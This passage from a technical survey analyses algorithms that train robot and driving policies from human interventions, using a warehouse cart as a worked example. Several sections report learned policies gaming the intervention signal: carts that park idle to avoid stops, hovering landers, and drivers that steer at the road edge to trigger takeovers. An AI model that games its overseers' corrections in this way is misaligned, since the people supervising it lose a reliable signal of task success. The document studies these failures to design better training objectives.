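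The paper's measure of informativeness is the width of the face in true reward, which is 85 here. A worker who also presses stop when the cart stands idle without a reason removes the parked corner from the face, leaving only careful driving. If the width is small, any policy on the face is nearly as good as the best one there, but even the best one may be far from optimal. Suppose an anxious worker stops the cart whenever it moves faster than walking pace, and every policy that avoids these stops returns between 30 and 35. The interventions are then very informative by this measure, but every remaining policy is at least 55 below the optimum.

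If some policy avoids interventions entirely, the face consists of all policies that never take an action the worker might stop or an action that can lead to a state where a stop is unavoidable. The goal of avoiding interventions therefore rules out some actions but does not determine how to choose among the rest.

Some other preference then decides which policy the learner ends up with. RLPD builds on an algorithm that rewards randomness in the learner's choices, which helps it explore. The paper proves that, as the weight on randomness shrinks towards zero, RLIF amounts to maximizing randomness alone on the reduced task, where the task reward is zero. The learner therefore favours places where many actions remain available. A cart trained this way would favour an open, empty floor over the busy loading dock, where the worker might stop most moves. The simulated lunar lander described earlier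 behaved similarly. If the weight on randomness is too large, the learner can cause more interventions than the policy it started from.

If the face contains at least two different visit distributions, then whichever policy the learner chooses, another policy on the face is better under some task reward. No general rule for choosing a policy avoids this, so the learner needs information from outside the intervention signal.

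### Adding a prior policy

The paper's method, residual intervention fine-tuning (RIFT), takes this information from a prior policy π₀, such as one cloned from recordings. The learner minimizes

(rate of interventions) + ω × (average divergence from π₀)

where the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and ω is a small weight. For a single decision with no later consequences, the best policy is

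π(a) proportional to π₀(a) × exp(−φ(a)/ω)

Suppose the cart meets a group of people, and the prior policy drives straight through with probability 50%, goes around with 40% and waits with 10%. The worker always stops the cart when it drives through. With ω = 0.1, the weight on driving through falls by a factor of about 22,000 and the other two actions keep their proportions, so the cart goes around 80% of the time and waits 20%. A learner with no prior would go around and wait equally often.

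The paper's main guarantee for RIFT is that the policy it finds has a rate of interventions no higher than the prior policy's, and strictly lower unless the prior already had the lowest possible rate. In the proof, the prior has zero divergence from itself, so its total cost is just its rate of interventions. RIFT's policy has a total cost no higher than this, and its divergence is zero or more, so its rate of interventions is also no higher than the prior's.

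This guarantees fewer interventions, but not necessarily more task reward. Suppose the prior cart gets a return of 60, but the worker often stops it for passing too close to people. RIFT might produce a cart that waits until each aisle is empty, which would satisfy the lemma with no interventions but lower the return to 40.

Another result does bound the loss in true reward. If the logarithm of the prior's probabilities is within ε of the true reward for every remaining state and action, the average true reward per step is at most 2ε + ln A below the best on the face, where A is the number of actions. This bound is vacuous for the cart with three or more actions, because ln A is then above 1 and the cart's reward per step lies between 0 and 1. The evidence that RIFT improves task performance comes from experiments.

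#### Results across intervention strategies

The experiments used optimal policies as simulated supervisors, which could only stop the learner. In most of them, a supervisor stopped the learner when its action lost more true value than a set threshold, and raising the threshold made the stops less informative. The stand-in for RLIF was the same program with ω = 0, so its data did not include the supervisor's corrective moves, as the data for Luo and colleagues' learner did.

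On the lunar lander, a simulated cheetah and a two-legged walker, RLIF did well when the threshold was low and worse as it rose. RIFT improved on its prior across the range of thresholds, and its advantage was largest with uninformative stops and a good prior. In one set of lander runs, RLIF landed successfully 62% of the time and RIFT 99%. The cheetah trained with RLIF bounced while moving forward slowly, which the supervisor tolerated, and the one trained with RIFT ran faster.

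Other tests used simple physical rules, like the one that kept RLIF's lander in the air. Like RLIF, RIFT learned to avoid the stops, but it still landed. RLIF's behaviour varied widely between runs, as one would expect if the intervention reward doesn't distinguish between the policies on the face. Under rules about horizontal motion, RIFT's remaining failures were crashes into the ground, which those rules didn't cover.

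The paper also tested rules that stopped the lander during its normal approach, so even the expert would have triggered them. The policy learned with RIFT still landed. It descended more slowly than the expert or the prior and sometimes circled back for a second attempt, so RIFT can find strategies that neither of them used.

A test designed to make RIFT fail confirms that its advantage comes from information in the prior policy that the interventions don't provide. The prior policy in this test was trained on the intervention signal alone, so it had no such information. It landed nearly half the time, and RIFT hardly changed that rate.

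The weight ω needed little tuning, and results stayed near the best as it varied by a factor of ten to a hundred. The way the program handles stops mattered much more. When the supervisor presses stop, the run ends, but the program should treat this as an interruption and still count the estimated value of the next state. If it treats the stop as the end of the task, with no reward afterwards, as may seem natural, the learner has a second reason to avoid stops, because a stop cuts off all later reward. In the paper's test with the penalty for stops set to zero, this effect alone made the learner avoid stops and caused its success rate to collapse.

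RIFT has not yet been tested with a human supervisor. A person's stops may be informative in some places and nearly absent in others, and the prior policy would then have to supply the missing information.

### Using a takeover to label the states ahead

When the supervisor also drives after stepping in, the corrective action can supply information missing from the timing alone. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) combines the two. RLIF penalizes the steps that led up to a takeover, whereas this paper's method, PPL, looks at the states the learner would have reached if nobody had stepped in.

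Every second, PPL predicts the learner's next ten steps, assuming that the learner repeats its current action, and shows the predicted path to the supervisor. If the supervisor takes over, PPL assumes that the corrective action would also have been better than the learner's action in each of the next L predicted states, and it creates a preference pair for each of those states. One term of the training loss penalizes the policy for giving the worse action in a pair a higher probability, and a second term trains it to imitate the corrections.

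Suppose the cart heads for a shelf and the worker steers left. With L = 4, the cart also learns to prefer steering left in the four states closer to the shelf, which it never reached. This label is less likely to be right the closer the state is to the shelf, because at half a metre the worker might have braked instead.

Cai and colleagues analyse this trade-off with the performance-difference lemma. Their bound on J(π_S) − J(π_L) is

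u/(1−γ) × ( √( (ε + 4(kM + ln 2)·δ_label)/(2k) + kM²/8 ) + 2δ_state )

The factor u is the largest difference in value between two actions in the same state when the supervisor drives afterwards, much like the recovery cost. The optimization error ε is how much worse the learner does than the supervisor on the preference loss. The label error δ_label measures how far the pairs differ from what the supervisor and the learner would have done in the predicted states. The state error δ_state measures how far the states in the pairs differ from the states the learner visits. The loss includes a constant k, and M bounds the log ratio of the probabilities that either policy gives to two actions. A longer horizon L reduces δ_state by adding more of the states the learner is likely to visit, but increases δ_label by making the labels less accurate.

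The bound is too loose to be useful for the cart. With u = 5, M = 2 and the k = 0.1 that Cai and colleagues used, it allows a loss of about 112 even if all three errors are zero. The state error also grows as the cart improves, because preference pairs come only from takeovers, and a well-trained cart spends nearly all its time in states where nobody takes over.

The trade-off appeared in the experiments. In a driving simulator, the success rate rose as L increased from 2 to 4 and fell at longer horizons. With L between 3 and 5, PPL did better after 10,000 steps than PVP, another method that learns from takeovers, did after 15,000.

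With human supervisors, PPL succeeded on 76% of test drives after 10,000 steps, of which people drove 2,900. PVP reached 46% with 4,900 human steps, and EIL, the method of Spencer and colleagues, reached 1%. In a comparison with a trained program as the supervisor, PPL reached 81% with both parts of its loss, 42% when it only imitated the corrections, and 4% when it used only the preference pairs.

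Cai and colleagues assume that the supervisor always knows the best corrective action and carries it out accurately, and they guarantee the learner's performance relative to the supervisor's. On average, PPL came close to its program supervisors but did not beat them, scoring 80% against 83% in driving, 80% against 84% in wiping a table, and 51% against 60% in fitting a metal ring over a peg.

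## Doing better than the supervisor

When people say that a learner can outgrow a flawed supervisor, they may mean any of three claims. For the worker, whose return is 70, these are:

- No ceiling: no theorem limits the cart to a return of 70.
- A floor: the cart returns at least some figure close to the worker's, such as 65.
- An improvement: the cart returns more than 70.

Having no proven upper limit on performance means little, because that is true of any method whose limits nobody has worked out. A lower bound allows the cart to be somewhat worse than the worker. Guaranteeing an improvement requires evidence of better actions than the worker's, and in the theorems below that evidence comes from measured outcomes, such as a reward, and not from the worker's behaviour alone.

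### One step of improvement

The oldest way to prove an improvement uses the supervisor's own Q-function. Let π₊ be the policy that always takes the action with the highest Q_πS(s, a), the return from taking a once and letting the worker drive afterwards. The worker's own actions have an average advantage of zero, and the best action is at least as good as the average one, so π₊ never has a negative advantage. By the performance-difference lemma,

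J(π₊) − J(π_S) = 1/(1−γ) × (average of max_a A_πS(s, a) over the states that π₊ visits) ≥ 0

If the best action beats the worker's steering by 0.1 per step on average, π₊ gets a return of 80. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal, 2020) starts from this well-known result, which holds from every starting state.

The improvement can be zero even when the worker is far from optimal. Suppose a narrow aisle saves a lot of time for anyone who drives it well, but the worker drives it badly. Under Q_πS, entering the aisle is worth 60 and going round is worth 70, so π₊ goes round, even though it would drive the aisle well. A second round of improvement, starting from the values of π₊, would take the aisle. But the worker can't demonstrate those values, because π₊ drives better than the worker does.

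*Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (2018) shows that if the supervisor's value function is within ε of the optimal one, a learner that looks only one step ahead can still fall short of the optimal return by an amount on the order of ε/(1−γ). For the cart, an error of 0.2 could lower the return by about 20. Looking several steps ahead before relying on the supervisor's values reduces the loss.

### Estimating the supervisor's values

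An engineer rarely knows Q_πS. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, estimate it by having the supervisor finish runs that the learner starts. In their algorithm, AggreVaTe, the cart drives until a randomly chosen step, tries one action there, and hands over to the worker for the rest of the run. The total reward from that step onwards is one sample of Q_πS(s, a). The program adds this sample to the earlier ones and trains the next policy to choose actions with high values, whereas DAgger would train it to choose the worker's actions.

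Ross and Bagnell illustrate why this matters with a road along a cliff. DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally. If the car drives off the edge at once, the expert becomes easy to imitate, because it then just goes straight ahead. A learner that only minimises disagreement could therefore settle on driving off the cliff. AggreVaTe's samples would show that this action has a terrible value.

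For runs of T steps, the best of the N policies satisfies

J(π_S) − J(π_L) ≤ T(ε_N + g_N)

plus a term for the worker's help with steering in early rounds, which vanishes as N grows. As with DAgger, ε_N is the error of the best policy in the class and g_N is the average regret, but both now measure lost value. Specifically, ε_N is how far the best policy in the class falls short, per step, of the best action under Q_πS. With T = 100, ε_N = 0.03 and g_N = 0.02, the cart returns at least 65. This is only a floor.

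The improvement gets lost in the last step of the proof. The lemma compares the learner's actions with the worker's, but Ross and Bagnell replace the worker's action with the best action in each state. This is valid, because the best action is at least as good, but it throws away the difference between the two. Keeping it gives

J(π_L) − J(π_S) ≥ T(Δ_N − ε_N − g_N)

where Δ_N is the average of max_a A_πS(s, a) over the states visited in training. If Δ_N = 0.15, the cart returns at least 70 + 100 × (0.15 − 0.05) = 80. Cheng and Boots (2018), in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, make the same point by measuring the class error against the expert's own actions, so that it becomes negative when some policy in the class beats the expert.

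AggreVaTe therefore guarantees an improvement only if the room for improvement, Δ_N, exceeds the learner's errors. Δ_N is small when the worker is near-optimal, but also when a bad worker's mistakes all lie in places the cart has learned to avoid, such as the narrow aisle.

#### What AggreVaTe requires

The supervisor must be able to finish a run from wherever the cart is, and someone must measure the reward. The learner must also be able to drive the routes that the supervisor's values favor. Ross and Bagnell describe an expert who takes a short road between two cliffs, but no policy in the learner's class can stay on that road. A longer, safe road also leads to the goal. AggreVaTe sends the learner down the short road because the expert does well there, and the learner eventually falls. The theorem still holds in this case, but ε_N is large.

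AggreVaTe also gets less data from each run. A run of 100 steps gives DAgger 100 labels but gives AggreVaTe only one value. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger first and then refining the result with AggreVaTe. They also derive a bound for the case where the program tries actions at random and fits the values by regression. The loss is then at most 2√A · T times the square root of the regression's excess squared error, where A is the number of actions. With nine steering commands and 100 steps, keeping the bound below 5 requires an excess squared error of about 0.00007, for values that range up to 100.

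*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses a version for a finite class that contains the supervisor's policy. This version keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that choose poor actions. If the values of the actions in any one state differ by at most 5 and there are a million candidates, the standard regret bound requires about 69,000 rounds to bring the cart's regret below 5 points of return, before accounting for sampling error. Each round also needs the value of every action in the chosen state. Stagger, which needs only the right action, took about 1,400 labels to come within 5 points of the worker.

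The guarantee covers the best of the N policies, which the engineer has to identify by testing. The last policy can be much worse. In an example by Cheng and Boots, the task has two steps and a policy is a single number x, used as the action at both steps. The first action moves the system from 0 to θx, and the cost is the squared distance between this position and the second action. The best choice is x = 0. With θ = 10 and starting from x = 1, AggreVaTe's next policies are 10, 55 and 220, each worse than the one before. With θ below 1, the policies converge to 0. Cheng and Boots show that regularization, which discourages large changes, can restore stability.

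### Several supervisors

A warehouse may have several workers who are good at different things, and picking the one with the highest return can waste what the others know. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a task made of left-or-right choices. One supervisor always goes left and the other always right, and each earns 1/2. A policy that switches between them once earns 3/4, and one that switches twice earns 1.

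Their benchmark is f(s), the highest value that any of the supervisors has in state s. A policy that always follows the supervisor with the highest value in the current state returns at least f(s) from every s. Suppose supervisor k is best in s. Since f is at least k's value in every state, following k for one step gives a reward plus discounted average of f at the next state that is at least k's value in s, which is f(s). The policy's advantage relative to f is therefore never negative. The performance-difference lemma holds with any function in place of the value function, so the policy's return is at least f.

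Suppose worker A has return 70 from the start and worker B has 65. A is better until the loading dock, which A reaches after 20 steps. At the dock, A's value is 30 and B's is 38. Switching to B there adds 0.99²⁰ × 8, or about 6.5, so the combination returns at least 76.5.

If one supervisor is best in every state, following the best supervisor gains nothing because the policy copies that supervisor. Cheng and colleagues therefore look one step ahead and choose the action with the highest advantage against f. With one supervisor, this rule gives π₊. The rule needs to observe only the supervisors' values, not their actions. Neither rule is always better.

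Their algorithm, MAMBA, learns the values by having randomly chosen supervisors finish runs. Its guarantee has the same form as AggreVaTe's, with f in place of the single supervisor's value:

J(π_L) ≥ f(start) + Δ_N − ε_N − (a multiple of bias + √(variance/N))

The last term covers errors in the training signal. More rounds reduce the effect of variance but not of bias, which comes from wrong value estimates. With several supervisors, some bias is hard to avoid because the best supervisor in each state isn't known in advance, so the learner has to estimate every supervisor's value accurately in every state.

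MAMBA also has a parameter λ, between 0 and 1, that controls how far ahead the learner looks. At 0 the learner makes one-step improvements, and at 1 it solves the full reinforcement learning problem, so the supervisors no longer affect the objective. Higher values of λ allow larger improvements but make the training signal noisier.

In simulated balancing and walking tasks, the supervisors were partly trained networks. On a cart-and-pole task with a single supervisor, one-step improvement clearly beat the supervisor but did not reach the optimum. MAMBA did best with λ = 0.9 and worst with λ = 0.5. Adding supervisors that were strictly weaker than the first still helped, though less so on the harder walking tasks, where the learner used more of its data to learn their values. Cheng and colleagues note that a supervisor must behave meaningfully, and that completely random supervisors give the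 learner nothing to improve on.

If the learner already outperforms every supervisor in some state, following the best of them there makes the learner worse. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023) adds the learner's current policy to the set of supervisors and updates it every round, so the benchmark never falls below the learner's current performance.

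### Sharing control with a weak teacher

AggreVaTe and MAMBA switch to the supervisor at random moments. In TS2C, by Xue and colleagues, the teacher decides when to take over, and the main theorems are about the shared policy.

The floor of 65 worked out earlier for their value rule allows for a loss of τ at every step. Only the learner's steps can lose value, so if the teacher drives a share w of the steps,

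J(shared) ≥ J(π_S) − (1 − w)τ/(1−γ)

With w = 0.2 and τ = 0.05, the cart and the worker together return at least 70 − 4 = 66. The published theorem weights w so that interventions count for more where the two policies differ more, but the proof supports only the unweighted share of steps that the worker drives. If the worker drives 20% of the steps and those steps contain 90% of the difference between the policies, the published formula gives a lower bound of 69.5, although the shared policy might return only 66.

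#### The ceiling for action comparisons

For the rule that compares actions, Xue and colleagues prove an upper limit as well as a lower one:

|J(shared) − J(π_S)| ≤ √2 · (1 − w)/(1−γ)² · √(H − b)

Here w is the weighted share, H is the average entropy (randomness) of the teacher's choices and b is the rule's threshold. They read the upper limit as showing that a weak teacher holds the shared policy back, but for the cart the limit is too loose to show this. There 1/(1−γ)² is 10,000, so with w = 0.2, a worker who never randomises, and b = ln 0.1, the formula allows a difference of about 17,000, although no return exceeds 100. For the limit to exclude a return of 90, the rule would have to let the cart drive only where its probability of copying the worker was at least 99.9997%.

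The performance-difference lemma shows that a supervisor who insists on similar actions can keep the pair's return close to the supervisor's own. Suppose the cart may drive only where it would choose the worker's action at least 90% of the time, and no single action beats the worker's by more than 0.5. The cart then gains at most 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 per step, and the shared policy returns at most 70 + 100 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 74. The value rule does not cap the return in this way, because it only limits how bad the learner's actions can be.

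#### The learner alone

When the worker leaves, the cart may visit different states from those it met in training. Xue and colleagues bound this difference by γ/(1−γ) times the average disagreement between the worker's policy and the cart's, counting steps where the cart drives as zero. Both the disagreement at each step and the difference in state visits range from 0 to 2. If γ is 0.99, the worker drives one step in a hundred, and the policies never agree on those steps, the bound is 99 × 0.02 = 1.98, which does not rule out the cart visiting almost entirely different states on its own.

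Another of their theorems bounds the drop in return in the same way, with a factor of 1/(1−γ)². In this example the bound is 200, which is vacuous. If the worker drives only one step in a thousand, the drop is at most 20, and the cart's return when driving alone is at least 45. The lemma gives a tighter bound. The shared policy differs from the cart's own only when the worker drives, and each such step gains at most 100, so the drop is at most 100 × 0.001 × 100 = 10 and the cart's return is at least 55.

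The lower bound therefore depends on making interventions rare. TS2C subtracts a penalty from the reward on the step before each takeover, much as RLIF does, but it also trains on the task reward. The theorems don't show that the learner beats its teacher, though if it does, the task reward is the likely reason.

#### Three levels of teacher

Xue and colleagues evaluated TS2C in a driving simulator with 100 training scenes and 50 new test scenes. They took high-, medium- and low-performing teachers from different stages of one training run. TS2C's learner converged within 200,000 steps with all three, and its final performance did not depend on the teacher's level. With the medium and low teachers, two earlier methods stayed near the teacher's performance. One compares the learner's actions with the teacher's, and in the other the teacher takes over where its values for different actions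 vary widely. With the medium teacher, TS2C also beat two standard reinforcement learning algorithms that had no teacher, so the teacher's help improved on learning from the reward alone.

In TS2C, the teacher evaluated the learner with its own value function, fitted to 50,000 steps of the teacher's own driving, and the weak teacher's evaluations were presumably poor too. RLIF's learner performed much worse when the evaluations were poor, but TS2C's learner also receives the reward.

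The earlier method that compares actions did best of all on a simulated pendulum. Xue and colleagues attribute this to the task having only one action dimension and the teacher's action being close to optimal. The method struggled on the hopper and the walker, and it did very poorly in driving with a teacher whose actions were less random, because the learner's actions were then less likely under the teacher's policy and triggered more takeovers.

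### Robots with imperfect operators

On a real robot, the reward is often just a signal that an attempt succeeded, but this can be enough for the learner to improve on poor corrections. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) studies a robot arm that adds small adjustments to an existing policy. A program that learned to copy the operator's adjustments succeeded in 3, 5 and 3 out of 12 attempts on tasks with a tray, a marker and a cup. The paper's own method, ARC, succeeded in 12, 7 and 8. ARC uses the operator's corrections only to restrict the directions in which the arm may adjust, and learns the adjustment itself from the reward. To test whether the restriction alone explained the difference, the paper also trained a copying program limited to the same directions. This program still made much larger adjustments than ARC in the same states.

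Results from driving are similar. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) retrains a driving model on takeovers recorded in ordinary use. A learned scorer chooses better trajectories for the moments before each takeover, when the model was still driving. In closed-loop tests, where the model's actions affect what happens next, the retrained model clearly outperformed both the deployed model and direct imitation of the drivers.

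#### Trusting the operator in some states

Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, vary by state how closely the learner follows the human. They noticed that operators act consistently when picking up an object but much less so during precise movements. Their method, SiLRI, fits a distribution to the corrections and requires the learner's action to stay within a multiple of the standard deviation from the average correction. A second network learns a weight λ(s) for each state. The weight rises when the learner breaks this limit and otherwise falls towards zero, which leaves the learner free to follow its estimated values.

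One of the eight tasks was hanging a decorative knot on a small hook, which takes operators a long time. SiLRI reached a stable 100% success rate after 60 minutes, while HG-DAgger fell to 40% as more poor corrections entered its data. SiLRI also inserted a USB plug and closed a bin in fewer steps than the human operators, though no theorem guarantees this advantage.

On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, Zhao and colleagues compared a skilled operator, who needed 99 steps on average, with an unskilled one, who needed 125. SiLRI's success rate stayed around 74% across the two operators. HG-DAgger averaged 63% after an hour, with a confidence interval extending down to 40%. The comparison is suggestive at best because it included only two operators.

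#### Rewarding corrections without rewarding mistakes

*Q-OIL* treats a correction as a hint about where to explore and gives the learner a small bonus for each step the human controls. Adding this bonus naively would teach the cart to cause takeovers. A bonus of 0.1 per step over a 50-step takeover adds about 4 to the discounted return, and ordinary value learning would credit this gain to the bad action that led to the takeover.

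The method prevents this with two value functions. One learns from the task reward alone and estimates what happens after each step. The policy follows the other, which adds the bonus to the current step only. In simulation, the success rate stayed stable as the bonus varied from 0.01 to 0.5, while a version with a single value function performed worse as the bonus grew.

The paper argues that the bonus causes no lasting bias because it fades as takeovers become rare. This argument doesn't cover the other part of the training loss, which has a fixed weight and keeps pulling the policy towards imitating the corrections. In practice, the pull seems to do little harm. On two-armed tasks with a pretrained model, the method completed a bag-packing task in 50% of 30 attempts and a pouring task in 70% of 10 attempts, compared with 0% and 30% for the same training without the bonus.

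#### When the reward is wrong too

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, consider a learner whose reward is also only an approximation of the real goal. They argue that the reward and the corrections probably go wrong in different situations, so each can make up for the other. Their experiments on Atari games and simulated highway driving support this but don't prove it. But if the worker steers the cart too close to people and the reward also favours speed over distance, neither signal will teach the cart to keep farther away.

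### Correcting predictable mistakes

SiLRI treats consistency as a sign of quality, so if a worker always steers a cart too wide at the same corner, the method trains the cart to repeat that mistake. Consistent mistakes are also the easiest to correct, provided the learner can observe the outcomes.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, prove a guarantee for doing better than the supervisor in a simpler setting. In each round, the learner predicts a number and may pay a fee for an expert's answer. The learner chooses a correction before seeing the answer and then applies that correction to it, whereas ordinary deferral uses the answer unchanged.

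Suppose the cart has to estimate the weight of each box, and its own estimates have a mean squared error of 4. The worker guesses 3 kg too high on average, with a standard deviation of 1 kg, so the worker's mean squared error is 9 + 1 = 10. If asking adds a penalty of 2, using the worker's answer unchanged gives a total loss of 12, so the cart should never ask. If the cart subtracts 3 kg from each answer, the total loss is 1 + 2 = 3, which is lower than the 4 from its own estimates.

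The difficulty is learning to correct an expert's answers while deciding whether to ask for them. The worker's first few answers don't seem worth the fee because the cart hasn't yet learned to correct them, and if it stops asking, it never will. Montreuil and colleagues prove that the total error from unfinished corrections grows only logarithmically with the number of answers requested. Their algorithm uses this bound to keep asking an expert whose corrected answers might still be worth the fee. The corrections are cubic functions of the difference between the expert's answer and the learner's own prediction. For each expert, the algorithm combines a correction fitted to that expert with one fitted to all of them, which gives it a reasonable initial correction for a new expert.

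The benchmark is an ideal learner that knows all the probabilities and chooses the best expert and the best allowed correction in each round, before seeing the answer. Over n rounds, the actual learner's total cost exceeds the ideal learner's by at most on the order of √n · ln(n + 1), with high probability. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million cuts the bound on the average excess per round by a factor of about seven. Since "no correction" is an allowed correction, the ideal learner never does worse than the best use of unchanged answers. Where the expert's errors are predictable and the fee is low enough, as with the boxes, the ideal learner does strictly better, and in the long run so does the actual learner. In tests on four data streams, the method had a lower total cost than seven methods that use answers unchanged.

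The guarantee assumes known limits on how far the outcome and the expert's answer can be from the learner's prediction. It also assumes that the best correction follows a fixed rule based on information available beforehand, and that the lowest achievable errors depend linearly on such information. The learner must see the true outcome in every round, and asking the expert must not change that outcome.

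Weighing boxes meets the last two conditions, but driving does not. A takeover changes where the cart goes next, and nobody provides the correct steering command after each one the cart issues. The fixed rule is also doubtful for human drivers, because people sometimes correct a robot towards a different way of doing the task, and such a correction isn't a predictable distance from the best action.

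## Bounding unsafe actions during training

A theorem about the final policy does not limit how many shelves the cart hits while it learns. The simplest limit uses two probabilities. When the worker drives, the worker's action is unsafe with probability at most e. At any step, the probability that the cart proposes an unsafe action and the worker fails to stop it is at most κ. Every unsafe step happens in one of these two ways, so each step is unsafe with probability at most e + κ.

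The expected number of unsafe steps is the sum of these probabilities, even if unsafe steps come in clusters. With e = 0.001, κ = 0.002 and 30,000 steps (50 minutes of driving), this number is at most 30,000 × 0.003 = 90.

The sum e + κ is slightly too large, because the worker can only steer badly while driving. If the worker drives 20% of the steps, the bound falls to 0.2 × 0.001 + 0.002 = 0.0022 per step, or 66 failures. Sixty of these are unsafe actions that the worker missed, so making the worker more alert would help the warehouse more than improving their driving.

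The miss rate κ depends on the cart as well as the worker. If the cart proposes an unsafe action at 10% of steps and the worker misses 2% of those proposals, κ is 0.002. If the cart improves until only 1% of its proposals are unsafe, κ falls to 0.0002, provided the worker stays as alert.

### The tolerance term in two driving theorems

Two papers on simulated driving prove more complicated versions of this bound. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, use a trained program as the supervisor. Their method, EGPO, lets the learner's action through if the program would choose that action itself with probability at least η. They bound the expected discounted number of unsafe steps under shared control by

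e/(1−γ) × (1 + 1/η + γZ/(1−γ))

where Z is the size of the largest set of actions that the program accepts in any state.

The proof applies the performance-difference lemma to failures instead of rewards. The steps where the program drives have an average advantage of zero, so only the learner's accepted actions contribute. An accepted action may itself be unsafe, or the program may fail at some point after it. The program gives unsafe actions a total probability of at most e and every accepted action a probability of at least η, so the unsafe actions within the accepted set have a total size of at most e/η, which is 0.02 if e = 0.001 and η = 0.05. For later failures, the proof multiplies Z by e/(1−γ), which bounds the program's expected discounted number of failures from any state.

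Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, replace the program with a person. Nobody can look up the probability that a person would choose an action, so their analysis of the method, HACO, assumes a miss rate κ directly instead of deriving it from η. The published bound is

1/(1−γ) × (e + κ + γe²Z/(1−γ))

The last line of the proof mistakenly has e² where the line before it has e. Only the version with e follows from the argument, and the difference is large for the cart. The table uses γ = 0.99, e = 0.001, κ = 0.002, η = 0.05 and Z = 1. If the steering and speed commands each range from −1 to 1, the set of possible commands has area 4, so Z = 1 means that the supervisor accepts at most a quarter of them.

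| Bound | Formula | Discounted number of unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sum | (e + κ)/(1−γ) | 0.3 |
| HACO, as published | (e + κ + γe²Z/(1−γ))/(1−γ) | 0.31 |
| HACO, as the proof supports it | (e + κ + γeZ/(1−γ))/(1−γ) | 10.2 |
| EGPO | e(1 + 1/η + γZ/(1−γ))/(1−γ) | 12 |
| EGPO without the tolerance term | e(1 + 1/η)/(1−γ) | 2.1 |

The term with Z is meant to capture the supervisor's tolerance, since a supervisor who accepts more actions has a larger Z, but it adds nothing to the guarantee. Both papers assume that the supervisor's error rate is at most e in every state, including those the learner's actions can lead to, so the direct sum already covers the later risk. The extra term appears because the proofs count the supervisor's future failures again at every step when the learner is in control, and drop the negative term that would cancel most of them. Z also depends on the units.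 If the cart's commands ran from −10 to 10 instead of −1 to 1, Z would be a hundred times larger, although the cart would be no more dangerous.

Both proofs have another gap, because they treat the size of the set of unsafe accepted actions as the probability that the learner picks one. This works when the learner chooses from a finite list, but steering commands are continuous, and a learner may concentrate its choices on a small range. Suppose the cart's two commands vary around its preferred action with a standard deviation of 0.1 each. If an unsafe patch of size 0.02 surrounds that action, the cart hits it 27% of the time rather than 2%. A cart that never varies its action could hit it every time. The direct sum avoids the problem by defining κ as a probability under the learner's own behaviour.

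The assumption about e is also stronger than it looks. Both papers call an action unsafe only if the next state is unsafe. A cart that accelerates towards the edge of the loading dock therefore commits no unsafe action until its last step. If the worker takes over just before that step, the unsafe action counts as the worker's. The worker's error rate in that state is close to 1, however well the worker normally drives. For the direct sum, e only has to hold on average over the steps where the worker is driving, but these include the hardest rescues, so a rate measured in the worker's ordinary driving is too low.

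EGPO's experiments are consistent with the broad claim that a safer supervisor makes training safer. When Peng and colleagues replaced their usual supervisor, which completed 86% of test drives, with programs that completed 60% and 30%, training became more dangerous. Raising η tightens the theoretical bound but gives the learner less freedom to explore, and at η = 1 the supervisor would do all the driving. In the experiments, this loss of freedom hurt performance once η was above 0.05.

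### Thirty violations against 2,768

Li and colleagues tested HACO in a driving simulator where each collision counts as a violation. A person with a steering wheel and pedals supervised the car for 30,000 steps, which took about 50 minutes, and drove for 8,316 of them. The car averaged 30 violations over three runs. The learner received neither the collision count nor any reward. The closest conventional reinforcement learning method, which received a reward with a penalty for collisions, had 2,768 violations in a million steps. On new roads, HACO completed 83% of drives and the other method completed 82%.

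The totals differ by a factor of 92, mostly because HACO's run was 33 times shorter. The rates per step, 0.0010 and 0.0028, differ by a factor of 2.8. A baseline that adjusts its collision penalty during training to meet a limit had about 1,840 violations in a million steps, which is less than twice HACO's rate.

A shorter run is a benefit if the learner ends up equally good, because the total damage before the cart can drive is what matters in a warehouse. The e + κ bound can't explain this benefit, since it limits only the damage per step, not the number of steps. The comparison may also understate how much the person helped, because the baseline's average includes a long period when it probably already drove fairly well. Li and colleagues did not measure e or κ, so the experiment doesn't test their theorem.

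The rates differed more in a small trial of EGPO with a human supervisor on a single map. The car had a total collision cost of 6 in 15,000 steps. A standard safe-learning method reached a similar success rate with a total collision cost of 452 in 185,000 steps, about six times as much per step.

None of these figures describes the learner alone. Without its supervisor, HACO's car had 0.79 violations per test drive, compared with 0.16 for a human driver and 0.73 for the conventional method. Li and colleagues also trained two variants that show how shared driving can go well while the learner learns the wrong thing. When they removed the penalty for causing takeovers, the car drove straight at the edge of the road, where the person always took over, and it never completed a test drive. When they gave every takeover the same penalty, the car stayed at its starting point, like the parked cart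 in the discussion of RLIF. HACO's penalty depends on how much the car's action differed from the person's correction, so the learner receives little penalty for a takeover that comes at the wrong moment.

### A bound that starts from the backup's safety

The danger rule of Wagener and colleagues comes from a method called SAILR. In that rule, F estimates the probability of failure with the backup driving afterwards, τ is the extra danger allowed for a single action, and σ is the slack in the admissibility condition. Let F₀ be the estimated probability that the backup fails if it drives from the start. For any learner, however bad, the shared policy satisfies

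probability of failure ≤ F₀ + (σ + τ)/(1−γ)

This proof also uses the performance-difference lemma, with F in place of a value function. The shared policy's failure probability minus F₀ equals 1/(1−γ) times an average of per-step contributions. Admissibility limits each contribution to σ plus the amount by which the chosen action is more dangerous than the backup's. That amount averages to zero when the backup acts and is at most τ when the learner acts.

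Suppose the worker, driving from the start, has a 1% chance of an accident, and F is exact, so σ = 0. With τ = 0.0005, the cart and worker together have an accident with probability at most 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06. With τ = 0.01, the second term is 1 and the bound is vacuous, because the learner can use the tolerance of one percentage point at every step.

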